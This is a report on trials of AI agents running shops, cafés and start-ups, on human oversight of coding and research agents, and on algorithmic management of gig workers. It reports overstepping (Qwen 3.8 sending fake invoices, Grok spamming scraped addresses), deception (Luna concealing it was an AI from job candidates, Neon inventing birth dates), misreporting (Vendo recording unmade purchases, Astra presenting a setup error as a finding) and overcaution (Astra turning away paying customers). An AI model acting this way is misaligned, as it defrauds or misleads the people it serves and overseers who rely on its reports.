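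People who watched the shop judged that procedures and roles helped more than the executive did, but Anthropic didn't test the changes one at a time. The models, tools and instructions all improved over the same months, and employees grew tired of haggling.

The explanation for the executive's failure is more convincing. Cash and Claudius ran on the same model and shared many of its blind spots. Both were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. In this trial, a second copy of a model was a poor check on the first, so we can learn little from it about how a different model, or a person, would have done as chief executive.

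People still did a lot of the work. Claudius couldn't pay for anything itself, so every purchase had to go through a person. People also delivered the goods and stacked the shelves. An employee stopped Claudius from hiring a colleague to guard the fridge for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. When Claudius mistook a vote on the executive's name for an election and declared an employee called Mihir the new chief executive, the project's overseers had to take back control. The overseers kept formal authority over spending, but their real authority depended on how closely they looked at each purchase.

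Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* that by June 2026, Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson thought people couldn't do much better than AI at running the office vending machine. He gave no comparison with a human operator. A live trial before a *Fortune* magazine conference went less smoothly. An agent called Vendo had to buy supplies for attendees, and about 25 of the magazine's journalists sent it requests. It lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it hadn't made and then ordered everything the night before the conference. Owners usually have to handle many tasks at once, and Petersson said that Vendo was very good with a single task but "a bit overwhelmed" by a hundred at the same time.

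### Andon Market

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco managed by Luna, an AI agent running on Claude. The company signed a three-year lease, gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate card, and told it to open a store and make a profit. Luna decided everything else, according to Stan (2026) in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. It designed the brand, commissioned a mural, set the prices and opening hours, and stocked the shelves with books, candles and games.

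Luna also posted job listings, interviewed candidates by phone and decided whom to hire. daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF* notes that Luna chose not to tell some candidates it was an AI when it judged that telling them would hurt its chances of hiring them. Andon Labs formally employs everyone who works in the shop and guarantees their pay.

Accounts of Luna's independence differ. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post from the shop's second week, Luna wrote that it made dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input. By its account, it had approved orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards before any person saw them, and it went to "the Board" when a tool broke or it was unsure about strategy. An SFGate reporter quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) wrote that Luna needed people to rubber-stamp all its decisions. An AI manager's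 description of its own freedom is weak evidence, and so is a single visit. Even if the reporter is right, the people rubber-stamping Luna's decisions have only formal authority over them.

The shop's human staff had some authority. Luna wanted no price tags, so that customers would have to ask it for every price by phone. Schäfer reports in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* that the staff overrode this and labelled the goods, though Luna still set the prices. An employee called Felix sometimes ignored an order to check the back room because it would have left the shop floor unattended. He told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was "almost like I'm running the store" alongside an AI with a checklist, though he also called Luna a decent manager. Employees at Andon Market handled the work Luna left to them, including problems Luna had created, much as they would under a human boss.

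### The worker who was late

In August, Andon Market fired an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. *Time* covered the firing in *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026), and KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026) describes the alarm about "robo-bosses" that followed.

In Stan's account, Luna played a smaller part in the dismissal. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. Luna issued warnings and arranged extra training, but took no contractual action as the worker kept arriving late. Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and asked whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

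People noticed that the problem had gone on too long, prompted the decision and made it official, while Luna supplied the rule and the recommendation. Petersson said that a human boss would probably have fired the worker much sooner. One case can't show how AI managers generally treat staff, but this one is better evidence that an AI manager may fail to follow through than that it will be ruthless. It also doesn't show what Luna would have recommended if its employer hadn't asked whether the worker was still a good fit, a question that invites a particular answer. Laws on automated dismissal would have mattered more if Andon Labs had acted on the recommendation without reviewing it.

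### What the shop costs

After about four months, Luna had sold 800 products for about $25,000, according to Schäfer, and had roughly $62,000 of its budget left. The computing alone had cost about $26,000, or $32.50 per product sold, while the average product brought in about $31 before subtracting what the shop paid for it.

At that rate, the computing would cost $78,000 a year. That would probably pay for a human manager, so using AI instead doesn't yet save the shop money. Cheaper models could change that quickly, but the shop would still need customers. The SFGate reporter saw no others there on a sunny weekday afternoon.

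The budget probably leaves out some costs. If it fell by $38,000 while $25,000 came in, Luna spent about $63,000. Computing would account for $26,000 of that, leaving $37,000 for stock, rent, fittings and wages. Two full-time employees on $20 an hour would cost about $27,000 over four months, leaving only $10,000 for stock, rent and fittings, which is very little. Either the computing or some other bills probably came out of another account, so the shop may have lost more than $38,000.

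### A café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm the same month, with a manager called Mona that runs on Google's Gemini. The company gave Mona $21,000 and told it to run a profitable café, be friendly and work out the details itself. People made the food and served the customers.

Mona did well at setting up the business. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that Mona arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff, obtained permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with bakeries. The café later passed a Swedish labour inspection. Most of these jobs have a clear end point, and somebody at the electricity company or the council would say if a form was wrong.

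The daily running of the café went worse. Mona sometimes ordered too much bread, and sometimes ordered it so late that the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a few employees. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs as saying that Mona ordered 120 eggs, although the café had no stove. Mona suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven until the staff explained that they would probably explode. The baristas put its strangest purchases on a shelf that customers could see and called it the "Hall of Shame".

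Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed Mona's limited memory, since Mona forgot old orders once they dropped out of the text the model could take in. This would explain the repeated orders, but not the eggs. The split between setting up a business and running it day to day also doesn't quite match the split between bounded and open-ended work. A bread order is a bounded task that Mona got wrong, and in San Francisco, Luna never got a permit for the shop's awning and sign.

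By mid-May the café had sold $5,700 worth of food and drink and spent more than $16,000. Andon Labs hoped this was mainly the cost of opening, but start-up costs can't explain the café's results in November. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*, reports that most days that month brought fewer than ten purchases, and that on many days the computing cost at least as much as the café took in.

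### Fifteen start-ups in 77 hours

Andon Labs gave the models more freedom in *Make Me a Million-Bench* by also letting them choose what kind of business to run. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five companies on 30 November 2026. Each company had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, a website and the ability to start sub-agents. Andon Labs set the objective, which was to make the most profit in 77 hours. It also set limits, which Faisal (2026) lists in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*: no unsolicited messages, easy refunds, delivery within 24 hours, and nothing a customer could get just by asking a chatbot.

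All 15 companies lost money. The losses below come from Andon Labs' figures for each company, and the revenue from Faisal.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

Astra came first without selling anything. Andon Labs credited it with calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy, although 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) adds that this conclusion came more from pessimism than from data. Astra still spent $65 per company on advertising, so an agent that spent nothing would have beaten all three models. It also interpreted the 24-hour delivery rule so strictly that it turned paying customers away.

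The ranking is also unreliable. If Astra and Fable were equally good at limiting losses, a gap this large between their averages would arise by chance about one time in four. Half of Fable's total loss came from one company, which sold printed funeral programmes. Fable's lead in sales is clearer, and an owner who wanted growth would probably have preferred its companies to Astra's.

Fable spent about $1,711 and took in $698. About 1.7% of the people who clicked on its advertisements bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. If Fable had matched that 4% with the same spending and the same average sale, it would have made about 26 sales and taken in $1,642, so it would still have lost a little money. The loss was therefore due to the test as well as the model, because three days is very little time to find customers. Many people given $1,000 and the same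 deadline would also have lost money, though the test included no people, so nobody knows how many.

The models differed in how often they asked people for help and how strictly they followed rules. Faisal describes the test as allowing no human help, but reports that Astra requested help 21 times. Astra also refused to accept websites' terms of service on a company's behalf. Neon did more by itself, including some tasks that the other two passed to a person. But it twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms, which Fable refused to do, and it promised customers things it didn't have yet. A person who is slow to answer would delay Astra far more than Neon, but an owner would need to watch Neon more closely.

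### Invoices for work nobody did

Bottleneck Labs, another company that tests AI agents, has run similar trials with fewer rules. In one, described in *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business—and Lost $447*, the company gave an agent a working phone app with 61 users and told it to grow the business as much as possible in 24 hours. The agent made some legitimate improvements to the app, then spent much of the day looking for a way to advertise it. It gained five users and no new revenue.

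In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each got $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as they could. None earned anything. Email providers blocked Qwen 3.8 for sending too many messages, so it instead sent strangers invoices totaling $12,431 for work it hadn't done. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 email addresses from job seekers' posts and spammed them. Almost every model spent most of the time asleep, and one slept for more than 40 hours straight. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices and shut down the email accounts.

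Andon Labs' start-ups may have sold only through Google's advertising partly because a clear rule banned unsolicited messages. The rule left their profit goal just as open-ended. But the two tests also used different models, so this is only weak evidence that rules can prevent some misconduct when tasks are open-ended.

Bottleneck Labs also reported that the seven agents used about $2,800 of computing, or $400 each, and spent only $360 on everything else. Andon Labs' figures for the 15 start-ups leave out computing costs. If computing cost $400 per company there too, the total would be $6,000, more than twice the $2,742 that the companies lost on paper. Including computing costs could also change the ranking, because an agent that sells nothing may still have a large computing bill.

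### Losing money and keeping the job

In all these trials, people set the top-level objective and AI agents chose most of the subgoals, whereas the proposal would have people choose them. People often did the bounded tasks instead, such as stocking Claudius's fridge and making Mona's sandwiches. The losses show that the agents managed badly, but the agents still made most of the businesses' decisions.

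Researchers gave the agents the job, though. Luna didn't replace a human manager by earning more, and an owner who cared only about profit would probably have replaced Luna by the autumn. Andon Labs has other reasons to keep going. It studies how agents fail, and in September it began offering the platform behind its businesses to other organizations. The shop also attracts a lot of press, and Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees little purpose in it except as marketing. These trials show that AI can hold a manager's job, but they can't show that competition would put it there, which is what would threaten an owner who wanted to keep making the decisions.

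Some of the agents' failures may not last. Luna forgot its own policy, Mona forgot its orders and Vendo recorded purchases it had never made. Better records might fix much of this, just as stock records that showed costs helped Claudius. Andon Market was still open in December and had switched to Claude Fable 5.2. That model lost money on all five of its start-ups, but at a shop with a three-year lease it has much longer to learn what customers want.

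Petersson has guessed that AI could run a company like Walmart within about two years, and a healthcare company within five. He suggests that large companies test this by letting an AI run a "shadow copy" of the business alongside the real one. This would be cheap and fairly safe, and would provide some of the comparison with human managers that these trials lack. It would work well when people can judge the AI's decisions without acting on them, for example by checking whether it would have noticed a missing bread order. Prices and new products would be harder to test this way, because real customers would respond only to the human managers' choices.

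## Who plans and who checks when AI agents do software and research work

Andon Labs let AI agents choose most of the subgoals because it wanted to see what they would do. People who use agents for their own work can make as many of the decisions as they like, so records of that work show which ones they keep for themselves. Some of the most detailed records come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which reads files, writes code and runs commands on a user's instructions.

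Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and sorted them into planning decisions, such as choosing an approach or saying when the work is finished, and execution decisions, such as picking the files to edit or writing the code. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. This is fairly close to the proposed division of labour, although Claude already made nearly a third of the planning decisions.

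A typical session had about four turns. In each turn, the user wrote an instruction and Claude took around ten actions in response. Claude took about 16 actions per turn when it made most of the planning decisions, and about eight when the user made most of the execution decisions.

The study leaves out non-interactive use, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity. People presumably make fewer decisions in that kind of use, so the 70% figure probably overstates their role in AI coding as a whole.

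The study also rated how well each user seemed to understand the task. A novice's instruction typically led to five actions and about 600 words of output, while an expert's led to 12 actions and 3,200 words. Novices reached verified success, such as code that passed its tests, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Having a software job mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people with software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else.

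People who direct coding agents can leave the coding to the agent, but they seem to do better if they understand the problem, much as aircraft-engine makers need to know about more than the parts they make. The size of this effect is uncertain because a model rated both the user's expertise and the session's success from the same transcript, so a session that went smoothly may have made its user look more expert.

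### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

By default, Claude Code asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users can also switch to automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 past sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 did so in more than 40%.

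Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. With four turns to a session, and if interruptions are independent, experienced users would interrupt about 31% of sessions and the newer users about 19%. Anthropic's explanation is that people stop approving each step and instead watch for trouble. This is plausible, but Anthropic could count only interruptions, not the mistakes people missed. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the tool enough to keep using it, and they may have trusted it more from the start.

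People most often interrupted Claude to correct it or give it missing technical information (32% of interruptions). Only 5% of interruptions were to change the requirements. Claude most often stopped by itself to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of its stops). On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask questions more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Drexler hoped for a similar arrangement, in which AI draws up the options and a person chooses, but here Claude also has to judge which choices are worth a person's time.

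Anthropic also examined nearly a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude. About 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing one line of code, but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds. But long tasks also have more places to go wrong, and people are checking a smaller share of the work on them. Some people may review the finished product later, which Anthropic can't see.

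### How long agents run and how long people take to read

Most Claude Code turns are short, with a median of about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then got somewhat shorter as the number of users doubled. The growth was steady across model releases, so Anthropic concluded that models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. That may be right, but many turns may be short because the task is small.

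Among Anthropic's staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This is some evidence that humans are not becoming more of a bottleneck while the agent is working. But Anthropic's staff probably know the tool unusually well, and the delay could come afterwards, when somebody has to review the code.

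Checking an agent's work can involve a lot of reading. Claude wrote an average of 2,400 words per turn, or about 9,600 over a four-turn session. That would take 40 minutes to read at 240 words a minute, and most people read code more slowly than prose. A person who read all of it could easily spend longer on it than the agent did, though nobody needs to, since some of it is commentary and automated tests can catch some of the errors.

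Neither of Anthropic's usage studies measured how long finished code waits for a reviewer. A good measurement would follow the same teams before and after they adopted agents, and record how many code changes they made, how long each change waited for review and how many repairs it later needed. Repairs matter because a team can clear its queue by approving changes that nobody has read. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* combines the two kinds of data this comparison would need, usage records from Claude Code and productivity measures from GitHub, where teams store and review code.

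### A town of coding agents

Some programmers run ten or more AI agents at once. Steve Yegge, a programmer who writes about these tools, regarded that as roughly the limit of what one person could manage by hand. To go further, he built Gas Town, in which an AI agent called the Mayor is designed to coordinate 20 to 30 worker agents. The agents have mailboxes for messages and a routine for handing over work. Gas Town also saves unfinished work alongside the code, so an agent that restarts can continue where it left off.

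Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen compare Gas Town, which runs a fleet of coding agents, to a very fast but messy factory, because it gives up some precision to get more done. It tracks which tasks depend on which others, and they think this coordination separates it from chaos. They note that people who delegate coding to such a system don't intend to review the result line by line. The user still chooses the aim, but hands over most of the work of dividing up tasks, assigning them and checking the results.

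In a passage that Willison (2026) quoted in August, Yegge wrote that he had meant Gas Town, his own fleet of agents, to be reusable but "only ever wound up using it to build itself". He said it worked brilliantly until Claude Opus 4.7 came out. The new model never started any real work because it always had "just two more things" to do to Gas Town first.

Each of those two things may have been a good bounded task. But a system for writing software can always be improved, and without an outside job to finish, the agents had no sign that Gas Town was good enough. A person who keeps the open-ended goal therefore has to turn it into jobs that can be finished, which takes more than starting the agents and leaving. This is one builder's account of one system, and other fleets may have done better. The account also shows that a new model can break an arrangement that worked with the old one, so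 somebody has to keep checking the arrangement.

### Ten thousand agents and one theorem

OpenAI gave a much larger fleet of agents a task with a very clear end point. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. The official description lists four statements, and proving any one settles the question. Statements A and B are that the flow stays smooth, and C and D are that it can break down.

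According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI's researchers heard rumours on 1 September 2026 that somebody had solved two of the Millennium problems. Their new internal model was doing unusually well in mathematics, so they set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and some easier ones. They gave some of the Navier–Stokes groups statements A and B, and others C and D.

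About 100 agents then solved one of the easier problems in around 50 hours. It concerned the Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no viscosity, or internal friction. The researchers decided Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target, so they moved agents from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others. One group of about 10,000 agents that received these ideas proved statement C about 88 hours after the first agents started.

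People chose the problems, made the first split and decided where to put the computing power. The agents worked out the mathematics and coordinated within their groups. They sent 2.7 million messages while solving Navier–Stokes, or more than eight a second. At ten seconds each, a person would need 7,500 hours to read them, nearly four years of full-time work, so nobody could have supervised this run by approving steps.

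We can't tell how much the researchers' decisions mattered, because nobody repeated the run without those decisions. Moving agents to Navier–Stokes looks important in hindsight, but the Euler result was an obvious signal to do so, and an AI orchestrator might well have made the same move.

Other people had already narrowed the problem down. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that the proof relied heavily on work by two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They had made idealized fluids break down by combining an infinite sequence of well-behaved flows, but their method needed an outside force that wasn't smooth, so it didn't meet the terms of the prize. The remaining step was to make the force smooth.

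Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had also been using AI models, including OpenAI's, on closely related problems, and Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI had benefited from their work. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the work before its release, but says it can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

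### What a proof checker saves

After the agents found the proof, GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours translating it into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Otherwise, mathematicians would have had to check a long proof that no person had written.

According to Quanta Magazine, people still have to make sure that the statement proved in Lean is the one they meant to prove. For example, proving that an imaginary fluid can reach infinite speed means little if the force pushing it can be infinite, so the formal statement has to require a smooth force. A person can check this by reading the statement and its definitions, which takes the same time however long the proof is.

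Passing the proof checker also doesn't make a proof understandable. Buckmaster and Alpöge had a Lean-verified proof about the Euler equations by 22 August, but Buckmaster called the first AI-generated proof he received "the most horrendous I have ever read". They were still working on a more elegant version when they decided to publish early. Buckmaster apologized that one of their three papers was "AI slop".

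A correct proof of a famous open problem is very valuable even if it is ugly. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated that the computing for the proof cost several million dollars, and OpenAI could be sure afterward that the proof was correct. The owner of the housewares shop could also spend a lot on agents to plan next year's stock, but no program could certify that the plan was right.

### Research without a proof checker

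Most research is more like the stock plan. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested models on tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. The October 2026 round used six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch scored the results by the standards it applies to its employees, and a score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely automate the task.

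The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a text limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models.

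This mistake shows why 65% of the quality doesn't save 65% of the work. A person who doesn't know which third of a report is wrong has to check all of it. Astra had completed the experiment and written it up, and a busy manager might have accepted the result. Only somebody who knew enough about such experiments to suspect the setup could have rejected it.

Epoch published another round with newer models in November. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that again none of the six models met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

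That last habit is a problem for anyone who wants AI to do the checking as well. A model that can't tell when a person's version is better will probably pass its own weak work and stop too soon. Using a different AI system as the judge may not be enough. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research? (2026)*, a study of agents that carry out research projects from the first idea to the finished paper, concludes that its AI reviewer "cannot be trusted in isolation". The study also used human inspection and a second kind of review, which covered the materials behind each paper and revealed three ways in which the research failed.

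A clear score makes results easier to check, but agents still have to come up with the ideas. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents had to invent a better way to train an AI model. The target was the improvement from a method in a recent paper by human researchers, which the agents had never seen. Progress toward the target was easy to measure, but the best attempts reached only 15% of that improvement, after using thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

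OpenAI's agents had a stronger model, perhaps a thousand times as much money, and years of human work on a promising approach. So the two results don't contradict each other, and the low score may not last. It would be unwise to assume that people will keep choosing research directions just because AI systems are bad at it now.

The case for people as judges is stronger for now, at least where no program can judge the work. If a firm has a program that can, as Lean does for mathematical proofs, it could let agents search freely and have its people spend their time stating the problem correctly. Otherwise, it needs people who know the subject well enough to reject a plausible but wrong report, and they can read only a limited number of reports a week, however fast the agents write them.

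But people can give up judging gradually, one task at a time. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. When Hong and colleagues gave the same model a more open-ended design job and many examples of Epoch's style, it crammed so much information into the graph that readers would have struggled to find the point.

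## Studies of software that manages human workers

Companies handed parts of management to software long before AI agents could run a shop. Uber and Lyft, for example, have far too many drivers for human supervisors to instruct individually, so software sends them to passengers and sets their pay. *Algorithmic management* is the use of software, with or without AI, to assign, direct, evaluate, pay or discipline workers.

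Kellogg, Valentine and Christin (2020), in *Algorithms at Work*, reviewed the research and found that employers use algorithms for three of a boss's usual functions, each in two ways:

| Function | Method | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Directing | Recommending | A crisis helpline's software tells volunteers which messages to answer first |
| | Restricting | Uber hid a passenger's destination until the driver accepted the trip |
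| Evaluating | Recording | Trucking firms log drivers' speed, braking and idling |
| | Rating | A company combined the views of managers, colleagues and clients into one score per contractor |
| Disciplining | Replacing | Upwork closed the accounts of freelancers who kept bidding without winning work |
| | Rewarding | Platforms hand out rewards as the work happens, as in a game |

The helpline's software found that the word "ibuprofen" was 16 times as likely as "suicide" to predict that a texter needed emergency help. Putting messages with such predictors first cut the response time for high-risk texters from 120 seconds to 39. Most of the review is less positive, partly because it starts from a theory that employers use technology to get more out of workers and that workers resist.

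### Matching drivers with passengers

Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), nearly all of whom worked at Lyft, describe in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* how the company chooses a driver for each passenger. Every few seconds, the software collects the waiting passengers and available drivers and pairs them up. In one example, driver A is three minutes from the first passenger and ten from the second, while driver B is two minutes from the first and five from the second. If the software sends the first passenger the nearer driver, B, the two drivers spend 12 minutes in total driving to their pickups. Swapping the drivers reduces the total to eight.

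The software gives every possible pair a score and picks the set of pairs with the highest total. This is a bounded task, which ends within seconds. Lyft's wider aims enter through the score. Leaving out cancellations and a discount for later earnings, it is:

*fare + value of the destination − value of the driver's current location*

The value of a place is what an average driver there can expect to earn over the next few hours. Suppose this value is $120 downtown, $95 in a quiet suburb and $125 at the airport. For a driver downtown, a $30 trip to the suburb scores $5 (30 + 95 − 120). A $15 trip to the airport scores $20 (15 + 125 − 120), so it is the better match even though the fare is half as much.

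After each match, the software uses the result to update its estimates of what places are worth. This is an outer loop like the one in the ten-agent shop, and it doesn't stop at any level of earnings.

The score counts drivers' earnings, not Lyft's profit. Lyft considered its own revenue at the next stage, when it tested the new method by switching it on and off for a month in every region. It couldn't give the new method to only half the drivers, because moving them to better places would also have affected everyone else. During the test, requests that Lyft couldn't match with a driver fell by 13%, and passenger cancellations fell by 3%. Lyft estimated that the change would bring in over $30 million a year and launched it everywhere.

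Uber uses a similar method in more than 400 cities. According to Uber's *Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Marketplace Balance*, drivers' earnings rose 0.52% and passenger cancellations fell 2.2% in tests. In slides, Uber (2018) described the larger problem as balancing drivers' hours against customer satisfaction "while driving growth", an open-ended aim.

These processes run at very different speeds. Lyft matches drivers every few seconds, Uber retrains its model every week, and Lyft's test took a month. The whole Lyft project ran from early 2020 to late 2021, so people could spend nearly two years changing the software's objective without delaying passengers. This is good evidence that people can set the measure for software that works much faster than they do.

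People at Lyft still had plenty of other work to do, including the integration. An early version of the method ignored some complications of the market and recommended poor matches in a noticeable number of cases. Several teams also had to agree on the launch, because a change in matching could affect the rest of the company.

### Prices, ratings and closed accounts

Uber's fares in Britain used to depend on distance and time, and Uber kept a fixed share, first 20% and later 25%. In 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing, which calculates the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. Uber made a similar change in many American cities. It told The Markup that pay there depended on base fares, the expected length and duration of the trip, demand at the destination and surge pricing (*Secretive Algorithm Will Now Determine Uber Driver Pay in Many Cities*, 2022). Each price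 is a bounded decision, but Uber hasn't published the full formula, so outsiders must infer its aims from the results.

Passengers then help evaluate drivers. Uber's *Colorado Deactivation and Suspension Policy* (2026) explains that a US driver's rating is the average of the last 500 ratings from passengers, and that each city has a minimum. In Minneapolis–St Paul the minimum was 4.5 in 2023, according to Uber's *Driver access to the platform* (2023). A driver with an average of 4.8 would fall below that if one-star ratings replaced about 38 five-star ones. Uber warns drivers who are close to the minimum. If they fall below it, Uber suspends them until they take a course, and if their ratings stay too low, it permanently closes their accounts.

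In the Colorado policy, Uber also promises that people will always play a role in reviewing accounts. Drivers have 30 days to appeal, and Uber normally answers within 14. Closing an account is rarer and more serious than matching a driver with a passenger, so a firm weighing the cost of human checks would be most likely to keep them here. But the policy can't show how carefully anyone reads the appeals, and Uber wrote it to comply with state law.

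### What happened to drivers' pay

*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) studied 258 British Uber drivers who had used their legal right to get their data from the company. The data covered more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. The table compares the year before dynamic pricing began with the year after. Its figures are adjusted for inflation and don't subtract costs such as fuel.

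| Average pay per hour | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting all time available for work | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Counting only trips and driving to pickups | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |

The two rows differ because Uber doesn't pay drivers to wait for their next job. Dividing the first row by the second suggests that drivers spent about 60% of their time on paid work before the change and 53% after it. Most of the loss therefore came from waiting, and a manager who looked only at pay per hour of driving would have missed that part.

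Uber's average share of each fare stayed at 25%, but it took a bigger share of expensive trips. If Uber takes 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare, its average share is still 25%, but it makes £17 instead of the £12.50 it would make by taking 25% of each. In the study, the amount Uber kept after paying the driver rose from £8.47 to £11.70 per hour of driving, although the earlier period included most of the pandemic.

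Of the 114 drivers with complete records for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. Binns and colleagues couldn't show that dynamic pricing caused this. Drivers told them that Uber had recently recruited many more people, which could have lengthened waits under any pricing system. The drivers also volunteered for the study, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to take part.

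The study also found that drivers' experience had become a worse guide to what a trip would pay. A model trained on trips from 2022 predicted 2023 pay extremely badly. But a model trained on 2017 trips predicted 2023 pay fairly well, so some of the failure may have come from unreliable models. A model trained on 2023 trips also predicted 2024 pay well, which suggests that drivers could learn the new pattern.

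American evidence is mixed. NELP's *Unpacking Uber Lyfts Take Rates* (2025), from a group that campaigns for workers, cites a Columbia Business School study in which Uber's share of fares rose from about 32% when upfront pricing began to 42% by the end of 2024. The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup* describes newer work by Len Sherman of Columbia, who found that Uber kept more than half the fare on some rides. He studied about 50,000 trips, but they came from only three drivers. Uber disputes his estimates and puts its average share at 21%, according to FeedBagel's *Uber's take rate exceeds 50% in some cities, driver study finds*. Different definitions of Uber's share could explain part of the gap. For instance, in the figures it gives British drivers, Uber subtracts passengers' discounts and third-party fees from its share.

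Gridwise's *Inside the Q2 2026 rideshare economy* (2026) reports that drivers' average gross pay per trip reached a record $15.78. Uber's average fee per trip rose by 14% in a year and Lyft's by 26%, both faster than fares. Pay per trip doesn't account for time spent waiting between trips, so it can rise while hourly pay falls. The evidence that the companies' share has grown is stronger than the evidence about how much drivers have lost.

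### Working around the software

After dynamic pricing began, Uber stopped showing British drivers what passengers had paid. Some drivers asked their passengers, and one learned that a passenger had paid £64 for a trip that earned him £32. Uber has since banned drivers from asking. The data requests behind the Oxford study gave drivers another way to find out, and the drivers also helped decide what the researchers measured.

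It is harder to judge whether refusing trips helps drivers. Some suspected that the software offered them less work after they turned a trip down. In the San Francisco Public Press article *Drivers Protest Uber's Black Box Fare System*, a spokesman said that Uber doesn't punish drivers for this. In the British data, drivers whose pay held up accepted slightly more trips than the others. Accepting more trips may have helped their pay, or they may have accepted more because they got better offers.

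Warehouse workers have less room to refuse. Kellogg and colleagues cite a 2012 account of a warehouse where handheld scanners recorded lateness and time spent looking in the wrong bin. The software turned these records into a score and alerted a manager if a worker's score stayed low. Amazon's software had goods stored wherever there was space, so similar items were no longer kept together. This may use the shelves better, but workers couldn't find anything when the system broke down. In the terms of the aircraft-engine studies, they no longer knew enough to do the software's job.

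Salespeople at a telecommunications company had more knowledge of their own to rely on. They often disagreed with the software's recommendations about which customers to approach, and they couldn't see how it made them. They pretended to follow the recommendations while using their own judgement. The company eventually fired many of them. The study shows that the company had the power to settle the disagreement, but not whether the salespeople or the software chose customers better.

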